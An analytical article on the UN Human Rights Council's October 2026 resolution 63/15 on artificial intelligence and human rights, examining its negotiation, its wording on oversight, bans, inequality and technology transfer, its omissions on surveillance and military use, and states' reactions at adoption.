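Switzerland's connection to AI was looser. With Morocco, it led two resolutions on transitional justice, which is how societies deal with mass abuses after a war or dictatorship, through measures such as trials, truth commissions and reparations. One resolution renewed a UN expert's mandate. The other was a substantive text, and in August Switzerland thought it might add references to new technologies to it. Neither set out general rules for AI, but by the end of the session the Swiss government was presenting both as part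 of a session focused on AI. In a statement of 7 October, reposted in *The impact of AI on human rights* (Ziegler, 2026), it called transitional justice an area where AI could "make a major difference".

AI also came up in Australia and Timor-Leste's draft on national human rights institutions, the official but independent bodies that monitor rights within a country. That year's version focused on the institutions' role in the digital space, including advice on the effects of AI. Poland and its partners on a good governance resolution planned a side event on 23 September about a study of AI by the Council's Advisory Committee.

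Each of these drafts dealt with a particular group, institution or use. Only the older digital technologies series covered the same subject as Bangladesh's text, and it had no draft before the Council that September. Instead, South Korea told the August meeting that the group would deliver a joint statement on new technologies, including AI. The statement would call for "coherence across the Council's work" and effective use of "existing processes and resources".

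South Korea spoke after Bangladesh and Egypt and did not mention their draft. It may have chosen its themes as a polite warning against starting a second series on much the same subject, although it had also complained about overlaps in 2025, before the Bangladeshi draft existed. Bangladesh seemed to be addressing the same concern when it promised not to duplicate existing work.

Austria, which had helped to lead the 2023 and 2025 digital technologies resolutions, was the only state in both groups, so it knew which wording on AI had drawn objections and from which states. It could also keep the older group informed about the new draft. Whether it joined for that reason is not on record. The two groups will have to coordinate soon, because the AI discussion that the Council ordered for June 2027 falls in the session at which the next digital technologies resolution would normally be due.

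## What does the resolution say about rights and limits on AI, and what was left out?

The AI resolution is number 63/15, according to *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, an analysis by the Oxford-based lawyer Yuval Shany published by the Institute for Ethics in AI. The press release and the news reports don't give the number. Shany links to a document in the UN's limited-distribution series, where the UN files drafts, so it is probably the text the core group tabled. If the sponsors revised that text orally on 6 October, the final resolution differs from it.

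The verb that opens a paragraph of a UN resolution shows how strongly the Council is asking governments to act. "Urges" and "calls upon" are requests for action, "encourages" leaves governments more room, and "notes" is not a request. News reports and civil society statements on 63/15 mostly paraphrase it, so they show which subjects the Council covered but seldom which verbs it used. Comparisons between 63/15 and earlier texts are therefore inferences, and holding a government to an exact phrase requires the UN document itself.

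No public record shows which state asked for which change. Without a first draft, the closest substitute is what Bangladesh and Egypt told other delegations on 24 August. According to the United Nations transcript, they mentioned AI in education, health care and public services, AI's influence on decisions about individuals, and the need to keep AI's development and use consistent with existing human rights law. Neither mentioned discrimination, surveillance, protest, companies, the environment or war.

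### The life cycle and human oversight

According to the Swiss news agency report in La Télé, the Council affirmed that every stage of an AI system, from manufacture to use, must comply with international law. The UN had accepted this life-cycle principle by 2023, and Egypt's remark in August about "development and use" was consistent with it. The core group seems to have kept the principle without much trouble.

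The agency wrote "international law", though, where the earlier resolutions refer to human rights. If the Council chose the broader term, the sentence also covers the law of armed conflict, among other things. But a reporter could easily have shortened the phrase, so this is weak evidence that the Council changed its wording.

The Council's description of the AI life cycle, "from manufacture to use", could leave out procurement. Most governments will buy AI systems and never build one, and they have the most influence over a supplier when they sign the contract. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution included procurement. OHCHR's June report did too, covering states that develop, procure, deploy or regulate AI, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

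According to the agency, the Council also asked states to consider AI's effects on human rights when they draw up laws and regulations. This is a modest request, since a parliament could debate the effects and then pass the bill unchanged. OHCHR had advised governments to keep checking an AI system for as long as they use it, which is harder to do and easier for outsiders to verify.

On oversight, the agency writes in French that any decision involving AI "doit être contrôlée par un être humain". *Contrôler* often means to check, although the obvious English translation here is that a human must control the decision. *Contrôle humain* is also an established French term for "human oversight", used as the title of the article on oversight in the French version of the EU's AI Act. The agency then writes that responsibilities must be established. Together, the two sentences closely follow a phrase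 the Council used in 2023, "human oversight, accountability and legal responsibility", in the same order.

The Council therefore probably repeated the agreed phrase and did not require a human to make every decision. A rule of human control would require an official to approve each refusal of a benefit, while a rule of oversight might only require someone to review a sample of refusals every month and have the power to stop the system.

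However, the agency wrote "any decision". If the resolution is that broad, it gives governments less discretion than the Assembly's 2024 text, which mentioned the review of automated decisions only as an example of oversight.

### Does the resolution ban any AI?

According to the agency's report, any application that fails to respect human rights "doit être bannie" (must be banned). No earlier UN resolution on AI had gone that far, but OHCHR had, and the wording that governments eventually accepted can be traced to its 2021 report on privacy.

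In that report, OHCHR recommended that governments ban AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. It also recommended that they suspend the sale and use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards existed.

| Date | Text | What it asks for | Which AI it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | OHCHR report on privacy | A ban; for high-risk systems, a suspension until safeguards exist | AI that cannot comply with human rights law; high-risk AI |
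| July 2023 | Council resolution 53/29 | Nothing; the Council only stresses the danger | "Certain applications" that present "an unacceptable risk" |
| December 2023 | Assembly resolution 78/213 | "Refrain from or cease the use of", "unless and until" safeguards exist | AI "impossible to operate" lawfully or posing "undue risks" |
| March 2024 | Assembly resolution 78/265 | The same, without the condition | The same, with special mention of people in vulnerable situations |
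| July 2025 | Council resolution 59/11 | Refrain from use | AI that is impossible to operate lawfully |
| July 2026 | Council resolution on disinformation | "Refrain from or cease the use of" | As in 78/265, without the mention of vulnerable people |
| October 2026 | Council resolution 63/15, as La Télé reports it | A ban | AI that fails to respect human rights |

When the General Assembly took up the idea in December 2023, it merged the two measures into one call and applied the condition to both. This is probably why resolution 78/213 oddly implies that safeguards could make it acceptable to use a system that nobody can operate lawfully.

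A call to "refrain from or cease the use" of a system is weaker than a ban. A police force can comply by switching off its own system, even if the manufacturer goes on selling it to others. To ban the system, a government has to forbid others to use or sell it, and normally has to set a penalty.

The two also cover different systems. Almost any large AI system will at some point treat somebody unfairly, so a ban on whatever "fails to respect human rights" could, read literally, apply to most large systems, though very few are impossible to operate lawfully.

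The Council most likely repeated the Assembly's call to "refrain from or cease", and the reporter shortened it. *Bannir* is an everyday verb in French, and a legal text would more naturally use *interdire*. The agency's sentence also comes straight after the one on the life cycle, and 78/265 put the life cycle and the Assembly's call in the same paragraph, in that order. If the agency's wording is exact, 63/15 is stricter than any of the resolutions in the table, which is possible but unlikely for a text the Council adopted without a vote after four scheduled consultations.

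Of the eight states in the core group, only Greece is listed as a sponsor on the UN General Assembly draft of March 2024, and only Austria and Greece on the UN Human Rights Council draft of 2025, although others could have joined after tabling. Both bodies adopted the texts without a vote. Reusing wording that these governments had already let pass was much safer than proposing a new prohibition, which some of them might have had trouble accepting themselves.

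Campaigners valued even the softer version. The free expression group ARTICLE 19 "strongly" commended the clause in *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights*, its statement on the March 2024 resolution, partly because the Assembly had addressed it to other stakeholders as well as states. Civil society had found it "an uphill battle" to get such language, and ARTICLE 19 urged governments to build on it in later negotiations. If the Council repeated the clause in October 2026, it did roughly what the group had asked. But the Assembly never said which systems it meant, and repeating the clause would not have clarified that.

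### Economic and social rights, and the environment

In the statement published by ISHR the day after the adoption, civil society organisations welcomed the resolution's recognition that AI affects economic, social and cultural rights, such as the rights to health, education, work and social security. Bangladesh had talked about these areas in August, so this part of the text reflects the sponsors' original aims.

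The addition is useful. In 2023 the Council had mentioned health care and education as areas where AI could help people. But hospitals can also use AI to decide whom to treat first, schools to decide whom to admit, and welfare offices to decide whose payments to stop. Losing a disability payment because of a faulty prediction is a human rights problem, even if nobody spied on the person or censored them.

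The organisations also welcomed the Council's acknowledgement that AI can harm people's right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. The Council had recognised this right in October 2021, and the General Assembly followed in July 2022. The wording was therefore already agreed, and the drafters of 63/15 only had to connect it to AI. That was easy to do because data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, and their chips depend on mining.

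The environment is the clearest example of a subject that the adopted text covers and the announcement did not. Neither Bangladesh nor Egypt mentioned it in August. The group may have already had it in mind and left it out of a two-minute announcement, or another delegation may have asked for it in September.

The organisations praised the resolution for recognising AI's environmental harms, but a state can recognise that data centres pollute without agreeing to measure or limit that pollution. The organisations seem to have been aware of this, because they asked the core group to examine AI's environmental harms in more depth in future.

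### Discrimination and marginalised groups

The Council told states to fight discrimination caused by AI, according to La Télé. The civil society organisations thought the resolution's language could have been stronger on how AI "amplifies risks and harms for historically marginalised groups".

A general duty not to discriminate ought to cover AI systems that widen existing disparities, but a government is more likely to look for this problem if the resolution describes it. For example, a police force might train a system on old arrest records that show many arrests in a minority neighbourhood because officers used to patrol it more heavily. The system sends more patrols there, the patrols make more arrests, and the new arrests go into the next round of training. The gap in arrests between neighbourhoods can then grow even if officers treat every individual the same way.

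The drafters could have drawn on resolution 53/29, in which the UN Human Rights Council recognised that digital divides "may reflect and amplify existing social, cultural and economic inequalities". The Council also recognised that the risks of new technologies can affect women and girls disproportionately, and that developers should consult disabled people when designing technologies that could help them. These passages cover digital technologies in general, but adapting them to AI would have taken little work. The organisations' complaint therefore seems reasonable, unless the adopted text contains more of this language than they acknowledged.

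Part of the explanation may be that other drafts at the same session dealt with particular groups, so Bangladesh's group could leave some of the detail to their sponsors. Under a resolution proposed by Armenia and also adopted by consensus, states are to protect the rights of women and girls where digital technologies are involved and prevent sexist violence that such tools make easier, La Télé reported. China's accessibility resolution covered disabled people, and Mexico had told the August meeting that its text on migrants would include language on digital technology. But none of the drafts announced with a link to AI focused on ethnic and religious minorities, who are among the people most exposed to biased policing.

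### Surveillance and protest

The organisations regretted that the resolution does not sufficiently address AI-enabled surveillance or AI's effects on freedom of assembly and association (the rights to gather peacefully and to form groups such as trade unions). In their view, AI designed and used for surveillance and control is already doing harm.

"Not sufficiently" could mean that the Council mentioned these subjects briefly or not at all. La Télé's report mentions neither these subjects nor privacy. It is short and omits a good deal, but it gives no reason to doubt the organisations' reading.

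The gap exists despite precedents. In resolution 78/213, the General Assembly had already urged states not to use unlawful or arbitrary surveillance. In July 2023, the Council had updated its resolution on civil society space with 53/13, which expressed "grave concerns" about conditions in many countries. *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society*, published by ECNL, a legal organisation that had contributed to the text, describes it as one of two resolutions that year with important safeguards for the digital age.

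The core group has not publicly answered the criticism. The closest thing to a reply is the Bangladesh mission's press release, which bdnews24.com reported hours before the organisations published their statement. The mission called the resolution's approach "balanced, forward-looking and human rights-centred", and said it recognised AI's potential for development and innovation as well as its effects on rights. Because the text began from AI's benefits, it was likely to cover police cameras in less detail.

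The sponsors had promised not to duplicate existing work, and they could also argue that surveillance and protest already have their own resolutions. The Council's resolution on peaceful protests is 56/10, which OHCHR was partly carrying out in five countries in 2026 despite its shortage of money. But the environment has its own resolutions too, and the drafters still included it.

A likelier reason is that surveillance is hard to negotiate. The 2025 talks on human rights defenders and new technologies were long and contentious, and the General Assembly's successor to resolution 78/213 went to a vote. Bangladesh's group wanted consensus and scheduled only four meetings, so it had good reason to keep any passage on surveillance short. This is an inference from the other negotiations, and no delegate has confirmed it.

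The group's starting point may also have mattered. In August Bangladesh had stressed AI that makes or supports decisions "affecting individuals", and La Télé's report opens with the need to prevent harm to individuals. But surveillance often does harm without any decision about an individual. If people expect cameras to identify everyone at a march, many will stay at home, and the protest will be smaller or will not happen. There is then no decision for a human to oversee, and nobody has an obvious complaint.

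The omission removes no legal protection. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, protects privacy, assembly and association whatever technology a government uses. In 2020, the UN committee that monitors the treaty addressed facial recognition at protests. But the Council's main text on AI has no clear statement on the subject that campaigners could quote to a government that disputes the committee's views.

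### Companies and remedies

La Télé writes that responsibilities "must be established" but does not say whose. When an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, the fault may lie with the company that built it, the firm that adapted it or the bank that ignored its warnings. Each can blame the others, and the customer may not know that AI was involved.

The UN Guiding Principles apply to every company in that chain, and OHCHR wanted governments to build on them in 2026. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the office recommended a "smart mix" of regulation and policy incentives to hold corporations accountable, along with independent risk assessments that involve the people affected.

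The drafters also had a May 2025 report by the UN's working group on business and human rights, issued by the UN Human Rights Council, on states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it. The report was especially relevant to them because most governments and companies in the countries that wrote 63/15 fit that description. It also covers remedies for people whose rights AI has harmed.

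A reference to the working group would have been easy to add and might have pleased India, which had objected to its absence from the 2023 text. It is unclear whether the core group included one. La Télé's report mentions neither remedies nor any duty on companies, apart from a call for states, the UN and "other actors" to support digital public goods.

If the Council adopted only the agreed phrase on "accountability and legal responsibility" on this point, it kept the 2023 position and added little. Someone refused a loan would still need a way to find out that AI was used, an explanation, and a court or regulator able to act against a supplier that may be in another country.

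### Military and security uses

Bangladesh and Egypt did not mention military AI or national security in August, and neither does La Télé's report. The drafters could limit the text to the "non-military domain", as the General Assembly did in 2024, or leave the subject out, as the Council did in 2023.

A resolution that doesn't mention military AI is better for people caught up in wars than one that explicitly excludes it. Human rights treaties continue to apply during armed conflict alongside the laws of war, as the International Court of Justice held in 1996. If the Council affirmed that all AI must comply with international law and made no exception, a victim's lawyer can argue that this includes a targeting system. If the text excluded military AI, the government's lawyer could easily reply that the resolution doesn't cover the system.

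There were practical reasons to avoid military AI. The UN negotiates on weapons mainly in disarmament bodies, which already had a draft on the subject, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). Its 22 sponsors included Austria, Greece, the United States and South Korea. Two members of Bangladesh's core group could therefore pursue the question there, with the support of some of the states that develop the technology.

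OHCHR had not accepted such a clear division in its June report, and Türk had called for a ban on autonomous weapons at the opening of the session. There is no sign in the public accounts that the Council took up his call.

National security uses of AI are harder to leave to the disarmament bodies, because many of them are domestic. An intelligence agency that uses AI to scan private messages is operating in a civilian setting, so limiting the resolution to the "non-military domain" would not clearly exclude it. Governments usually defend such programmes under the exceptions in human rights law, which require a restriction to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Assembly had spelled out those tests for targeted surveillance tools in resolution 78/213. If the Council had repeated them for AI, it would also have answered part of the civil society complaint about surveillance.

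## What does it say about unequal access to AI and the UN's next steps?

Bangladesh wanted the resolution to help countries that use AI built elsewhere, and the Council gave this aim considerable space in the text. According to the civil society statement published by ISHR, the Council acknowledged that AI adoption is uneven within and among countries, and that AI development and the wealth it creates are "highly concentrated".

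Velez, writing for the International Commission of Jurists, gives a stronger account, in which the Council insisted on the need to keep technical capacities from ending up "in the hands of a few actors". The two descriptions may refer to the same paragraph. A government could quote a stated need to prevent concentration in support of stricter competition law or a public computing centre, whereas an acknowledgement would only note that the concentration exists. The Commission's statement reviews the whole session and deals with AI briefly, so "insists" may be Velez's word rather than the Council's. Neither account identifies the "few actors", who could be companies, the countries that host them, or both.

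Yuval Shany's analysis for the Institute for Ethics in AI gives the most detailed account. The resolution has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs, and much of the language on inequality is in the preamble. There the Council refers to digital divides within and between countries and to AI's potential to deliver services on a large scale. Shany notes that the preamble also mentions privacy, effective remedies and human rights due diligence, all of which the Swiss agency report left out.

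The preamble also covers "low-resources languages", meaning languages with little digital text for training AI models. A health chatbot may give reliable advice in English but not in a language of rural Nepal, even if speakers of both can use it.

### A part in making the rules

All countries, including developing ones, must be able to take part in discussions on regulating AI, according to the agency report, La Télé's *IA* (2026). In the preamble, the Council calls for their "full, equal and meaningful participation". Bangladesh had asked for "meaningful participation" in August, and the sponsors kept that phrase. Without a first draft, it is impossible to tell whether "full, equal" came from the consultations. The longer version is a standard UN phrase, used in resolutions on women in peace talks, and would have been easy to accept.

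According to Shany's summary, the Council says in the operative part that AI governance should take account of different national contexts and capacities. This could help a ministry with two data specialists, which cannot assess as many systems as a rich country could and may need to start with the riskiest. But a government could also cite this wording to avoid examining its police software at all.

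A right to attend meetings is also of limited use to a government with nobody to send. Small missions had the same problem in September, when consultations overlapped.

La Télé also reports that the Council called on states, the UN and others to support digital public goods, particularly access to digital infrastructure. The UN uses "digital public goods" for open-source software, open data, open AI models and similar resources that anyone may use and that respect privacy and do no harm. Infrastructure is a separate problem, because a clinic that downloads a free model still needs a reliable connection, electricity and a computer powerful enough to run it. The Council addressed its call to everybody, so no particular government has to pay for this.

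### The dispute over technology transfer

According to Shany, the Council calls in the preamble for capacity development, knowledge-sharing, technology transfer and access to open models. Rich governments seldom object to the first two, which mostly mean training and advice. Xinhua reported that supporters of China's accessibility resolution, including Cuba and Egypt, saw in it a call for technical assistance to developing countries.

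Technology transfer is harder to agree on, because it can mean asking companies to share technology they would rather sell. Developing countries can base their claim to it on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the Council cites in the preamble. States that join this treaty promise to work towards these rights partly through "international assistance and co-operation, especially economic and technical". Developing countries can also invoke the right to development, which the General Assembly proclaimed in a 1986 declaration that the US voted against.

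They argue that a government cannot protect people's health or education with tools it cannot get, so countries that have the tools should help. For AI, they can add that companies train their systems on data from all over the world and hire low-paid workers in poorer countries to label it. If technology transfer is purely voluntary, the decision is left to the companies that gain most from refusing.

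Opponents, mostly Western governments, reply that private companies own most of the technology, so a government that promised to hand it over would be promising property it doesn't own. Companies may also invest less if they expect to lose what they develop, and the World Trade Organization already has rules on patents and trade secrets. Many of these governments also distrust the right to development because it can give states claims against one another, whereas human rights law mainly concerns what a government owes the people under its control. A government could blame unrelated abuses on a lack of technology.

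Both sides have a point, but ownership is only part of the problem for AI. A manufacturer that gets the formula and the know-how can usually make a medicine, while a country that gets a free model may still lack the chips to run it and the engineers to adapt it to local needs. Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, avoid much of the dispute because their owners have already chosen to share them. Asking for access to open models therefore requires little from their owners, but it does not assure developing countries that the same companies will publish their next model.

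Human rights are also a reason for caution about transferring AI. A government can use the same image recognition system to find tumours or to identify people at a protest. The civil society groups thought the resolution was weak on surveillance, and a rich country could cite that weakness as a reason not to promise to share the technology.

Votes in the Council's July 2025 session show how far apart members are on international cooperation:

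| July 2025 resolution | In favour | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement of international cooperation | 30 | 16 | 1 |
| Human rights and international solidarity | 27 | 16 | 4 |
| Access to medicines and vaccines | 32 | 0 | 15 |

The figures come from UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session after Adopting 25 Resolutions*. At the same session, the Council adopted without a vote a resolution on the contribution of development to human rights, which its sponsors had revised orally. Language on development can therefore pass by consensus if the sponsors are willing to adjust it.

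Diplomats usually do so by adding a qualifier, such as "on mutually agreed terms", the phrase in the Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI. Adding "voluntary" means that nobody may force the owner to make a deal at all. The difference matters most for compulsory licences, through which a government lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent.

Shany mentions no qualifier in his summary of the preamble of 63/15, but summaries often drop such phrases. The EU insisted on such wording in the 2025 debate on medicines, so its members Austria and Greece would probably not have sponsored a call for technology transfer without at least "on mutually agreed terms". The developing countries in the core group had already let that phrase pass in the Assembly. The Council therefore probably used it, though this is unconfirmed. In any case, preamble paragraphs contain no requests to states,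 so unless the Council repeated the call in an operative paragraph, no government has to transfer technology or explain why it hasn't.

The core group included states from both sides of an earlier contest over AI. In March 2024, Greece sponsored the US-led draft in the UN General Assembly. Three months later, Algeria and Egypt sponsored a Chinese-led draft, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which listed 28 sponsors, none of them Western. At least four African states (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) were also listed as sponsors of the US-led draft. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, so states did not have to choose between them.

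China continued to court developing countries in Geneva. Wang Nian, a counsellor at its mission, told the September side event on AI that China was committed to responding to the calls of the Global South, Xinhua reported. Wang also pointed to joint statements on AI and human rights that China had presented to the Council. Countries with similar concerns could support the Bangladeshi text, which came from neither the United States nor China.

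Shany counts 13 sponsors for the resolution, from four of the UN's five regional groups. That is only five more than the core group and far fewer than China's accessibility resolution had. This is probably the number at tabling, and others may have joined before the Council acted.

### A discussion in June 2027, then a report

According to La Télé, the Council ordered a discussion on AI for June 2027, and OHCHR must, among other things, deliver a report in a year. The discussion would fall in the Council's 65th session. A report due a year after October 2026 would normally go to the 66th, in September and October 2027.

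The agency doesn't specify the form of the discussion or the subject of the report. The Council might hold a panel, at which invited experts speak and states respond, or a dialogue in which states question a report's author. A panel seems more likely, because the discussion comes before the report.

If so, the report may only summarise what the speakers said. The Council often asks for such summaries. In July 2025, according to UN Geneva, it ordered a panel on how digital technologies can help end female genital mutilation, and asked OHCHR to summarise the discussion in a report three sessions later. A new study of AI would be more useful, but it would need to add something to OHCHR's June 2026 report on what states must do.

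OHCHR also has older assignments on closely related subjects:

| Date | Task or event | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| By early 2027 | OHCHR holds an open meeting on digital technologies and reports on it to the 64th session | Council resolution 59/11 |
| June 2027 | The Council discusses AI | Resolution 63/15 |
| June 2027 | World AI summit in Geneva | Swiss government |
| About October 2027 | OHCHR delivers its report under the AI resolution | Resolution 63/15 |
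| Early 2028 | OHCHR delivers studies on AI and disinformation, and on threats to free expression | Two resolutions of July 2026 |

The disinformation study alone will cover synthetic media, automated systems and coordinated campaigns, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*. OHCHR is to consult other UN bodies, technical experts and civil society for the study. Many of them will presumably have views on the AI report too, so OHCHR could save time by consulting them once about both.

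A stronger option would have been a special rapporteur or a working group on AI, with a mandate to visit countries, take up individual cases and report every year. Bangladesh promised in August not to create "parallel mechanisms", which made either unlikely. La Télé mentions no such proposal, though a delegation may have made one during the consultations.

Cost was a good reason to ask for less. Three more years of the independent expert on sexual orientation and gender identity were estimated to cost about 20 times as much as the Council's 2025 resolution on digital technologies, including its study and meetings.

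Press reports on the AI resolution do not include its cost. The President told a 2024 meeting that the secretariat publishes its estimates on the Council's extranet, a website for delegations, according to the UN Human Rights Council record. One discussion and one report should cost roughly what the 2025 resolution did, though any other tasks for OHCHR would add to that. The Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 60th session of the Human Rights Council* counts 33 texts with budget implications among the 37 adopted in autumn 2025.

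### Paying for the follow-up

The Council can order a report, but it relies on the General Assembly to approve the UN's budget. Even a task with an approved budget can lack money if governments have not paid their contributions.

In June 2025, Türk wrote to the Council's President, Jürg Lauber, that his office could not deliver some of the activities the Council had ordered for 2025 and 2026. The Council expressed concern and asked for two updates by the end of the year, UN Geneva reported. Lauber encouraged diplomats in Geneva to follow up with their colleagues in New York, so that the governments that had voted for the work would also fund it.

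The shortage was still limiting the UN's human rights work in August 2026. Independent experts were down to about one country visit a year for each mandate, according to the UN transcript of the organisational meeting. OHCHR could not organise that month's session of the Advisory Committee, whose work the Council cites in the preamble of the AI resolution. But it expected to deliver all the thematic reports for September that it had earlier listed as at risk, even if some would be late. The AI report will therefore probably appear, but perhaps late and based on less research.

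States have also recently changed experts' mandates to require fewer reports. ISHR calculates that the General Assembly will receive 17 fewer as a result: five in 2026, seven in 2027 and five in 2028. Western states led most of these cuts, often together with countries from other regions. Civil and political rights and the rights of specific groups, such as children and disabled people, account for more than 72 per cent of the lost thematic reporting. ISHR fears this will weaken oversight. An AI rapporteur appointed in October 2026 would have started work under the same pressure, with money for perhaps one country visit a year.

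A short list of tasks was therefore easier to defend than a permanent mandate, and the Council can still ask for more in a later resolution. But with only a single report, nobody has the job of checking whether governments act on it.

### The other AI talks

The Council also asked for stronger international cooperation and more coherence between initiatives, La Télé reports. According to Shany, the Council mentions the Global Digital Compact, the 2026 Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the resolution's preamble.

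In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they decided to create the panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI without telling governments what to do. At the Dialogue, governments and others discuss how to govern AI, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI.

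The preamble creates no formal link between these processes and the Council. The Assembly set up the panel and the Dialogue, and the Council cannot instruct either. If the OHCHR report is to influence the Dialogue, governments will have to raise it there. The report will probably come too late for the 2027 Dialogue, because it is not due until the autumn. The panel's work can more easily inform OHCHR's, since OHCHR can use the panel's findings on what AI systems do and concentrate on what human rights law requires.

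The Geneva summit in June 2027 belongs to a series that the British government started outside the UN, at Bletchley Park in 2023, with 28 countries. Later hosts invited many more, but unlike at the Council, no state has a right to attend. The resolution's call to include everyone in talks on regulation therefore gives developing countries a useful argument when the Swiss government draws up the programme and guest list. La Télé says the summit will address regulation. Five members of the Swiss parliament's lower house were already asking for more than non-binding declarations.

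The Council's discussion and the summit are due in the same city in the same month. If the Council meets first, its members could take their conclusions to the summit. But small missions would have to prepare for both at once.

OHCHR will probably start work on its report for the Council with a public call for written contributions, as it often does. Civil society groups could then press for the detail on environmental harm and surveillance that they found lacking in the resolution, and developing countries could ask OHCHR to examine what access to AI would cost them.

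## What did states say when the resolution was adopted?

Bangladesh is the only state whose view of the adopted resolution is known, and that view comes from a press release, not a speech to the Council. No published account of 6 October quotes a delegate in the chamber or mentions an oral revision, an explanation of position or a dissociation.

It is unclear which governments praised the resolution, objected to it or said nothing when the Council adopted it, because the UN's written records of that day's meetings have not been found. The people who wrote about the adoption had aims other than reporting what states said: the Swiss news agency summarised the resolution in a few paragraphs, Bangladesh's mission announced a success, and Yuval Shany analysed the text for the Institute for Ethics in AI. The speeches probably survive on video, since the Council meets in public and the UN normally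 keeps recordings of its meetings.

### When the Council acted

La Télé published the agency's story at 3.04 p.m. on 6 October, after the Council had adopted both the AI resolution and Armenia's resolution on women and girls. Afternoon meetings usually start at 3 p.m., as did the one covered by the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 44th meeting* (2025), so the Council almost certainly adopted the AI text before the lunch break. The UN keeps a separate record of each meeting, so the introduction and any general comments should be in the morning's record.

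Some of the explanations may be in a different record, because states often save them for the end of an agenda item. On 7 October 2025, the day before that autumn's session closed, the Council was still considering item 3 in the afternoon. If it followed a similar timetable in 2026, states could have commented on the AI resolution several hours after adopting it, or even the next day.

The UN issued the 2025 record on 29 October, 22 days after the meeting. At that pace, the records for 6 October 2026 would have come out by the end of October, but none had turned up by early December. The UN also publishes lists of speakers, and *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (United Nations, 2026) includes one for an earlier debate at the same session. A speaker list for 6 October would show who spoke and at what stage, but not what they argued.

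### Bangladesh's account

Bangladesh led the core group, so it probably gave the introductory speech, but bdnews24.com's report on the Bangladeshi mission's press release does not name a speaker. The mission called the adoption "an important milestone".

The speech probably made the press release's argument that the text balances AI's potential against its effects on rights. It may also have included things a press release would leave out, such as thanks to particular delegations, late changes to the wording or an admission that some states were still unhappy.

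The Bengali report says the Council adopted the resolution *sarbasammatikrame*, literally "with everyone's agreement", which can be translated as "unanimously" or "by consensus". "By consensus" is safer because Shany writes that the Council adopted the text "without a vote", which would still be accurate if a state had dissociated itself, as China did from the 2023 digital technologies resolution.

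The only other recorded support comes from the co-sponsors. Shany counts 13 sponsors from four of the UN's five regional groups but doesn't name them. The core group includes states from every regional group except Eastern Europe. If his count is right, none of the other five sponsors was from Eastern Europe, so Czechia, which in 2025 had thanked the sponsors of the digital technologies resolution for their wording on AI, was not a sponsor.

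Czechia may still have supported the 2026 text or signed up late. The meeting record should give the final number of sponsors.

### The order of speakers

The United Nations speaker list for a sustainable development draft in March 2026 shows the stages an item 3 text goes through when the Council adopts it without a vote. The AI draft would normally have gone through the same stages.

| Stage | Sustainable development draft, March 2026 | AI draft, October 2026 |
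|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Ecuador | Core group, led by Bangladesh; speaker unknown |
| Oral revision | None listed | Unknown |
| General comments | Cyprus for the European Union, Ethiopia, Egypt, Thailand, Cuba, France | Unknown |
| Explanations before adoption | India | Unknown |
| Decision | Adopted without a vote | Adopted without a vote |
| Explanations after adoption, on all item 3 texts | Switzerland, Kuwait for a group of Gulf states, Spain, Egypt, Indonesia | Unknown |

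Every state that spoke on the March draft held a Council seat. If the October meeting was similar, most of the general comments came from Council members, and the six core group members without seats had little chance to speak beyond the introduction.

Egypt and Kuwait, the two core group members with seats on the Council, could have made general comments in support of the draft, but as sponsors they could not explain their votes on it. If either is listed among the closing explanations of vote for October, it was probably speaking about other item 3 texts, unless it had withdrawn its sponsorship.

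No European Union statement on the AI draft has turned up, even among those its Geneva delegation publishes online, which include the EU's speech of 8 September in the debate on the High Commissioner's report. No British statement has turned up either. An EU statement would be easy to miss in a speaker list because the EU has no seat on the Council and a member state may speak for it, as Cyprus did in March. Since Austria and Greece helped to write the draft, the EU may have had little to add, but it could also have wanted to explain how it interpreted the passage on technology transfer.

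### Was there an oral revision?

A UN closing summary of the September session would probably show what states said when the resolution was adopted, but none has been found. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-First Regular Session after Adopting 38 Resolutions* (2026), which covers the March session, notes an oral revision to a resolution on Iran's attacks on other states.

None of the accounts of the AI resolution mentions a revision. This is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, because outsiders can easily miss a change read out in the chamber, as GPD may have done in 2023.

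If the text was revised, Shany's summary may not match the final version, and the changes could show which paragraph was still in dispute that morning.

### Remarks on AI outside the debate

Several governments talked about AI in Geneva during the session, and their remarks could easily be mistaken for positions on Bangladesh's draft.

| Date (2026) | Who spoke | Council seat | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
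| 16 September | China | Yes | AI and human rights, at a side event |
| 5 October | China, supported by Cuba and Egypt | Yes, all three | The accessibility resolution |
| 6 October | Bangladesh, in a press release | No | The AI resolution |
| 7 October | Switzerland, in a government statement | Yes | The session as a whole |

The Chinese counsellor Wang Nian spoke at the side event on the day consultations on the AI draft began, so he couldn't have been commenting on the final text. He called for a "people-centered, inclusive, and mutually beneficial approach" to AI, Xinhua reported. He wanted the technology to empower disabled people, the elderly, women and children. His remarks are the most likely to be mistaken for a statement on the adopted resolution, because he also speaks for China when the Council acts on drafts. In March, he explained China's votes on Ukraine and on Israeli settlements.

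China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke about AI in the chamber the day before the AI resolution was due for action, but he was introducing China's draft on accessibility. Neither his speech nor the support from Cuba and Egypt that Xinhua reported amounts to a position on the AI resolution. China's record on the digital technologies resolutions is mixed, so it doesn't show where China stood on the AI resolution either.

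Switzerland opened its statement, which Ziegler reposted, by saying that the session focused on the risks AI poses to human rights and the opportunities it offers for protecting them. Bangladesh claimed a similar balance for its text. But Switzerland did not take a position on any paragraph of resolution 63/15 in its opening summary.

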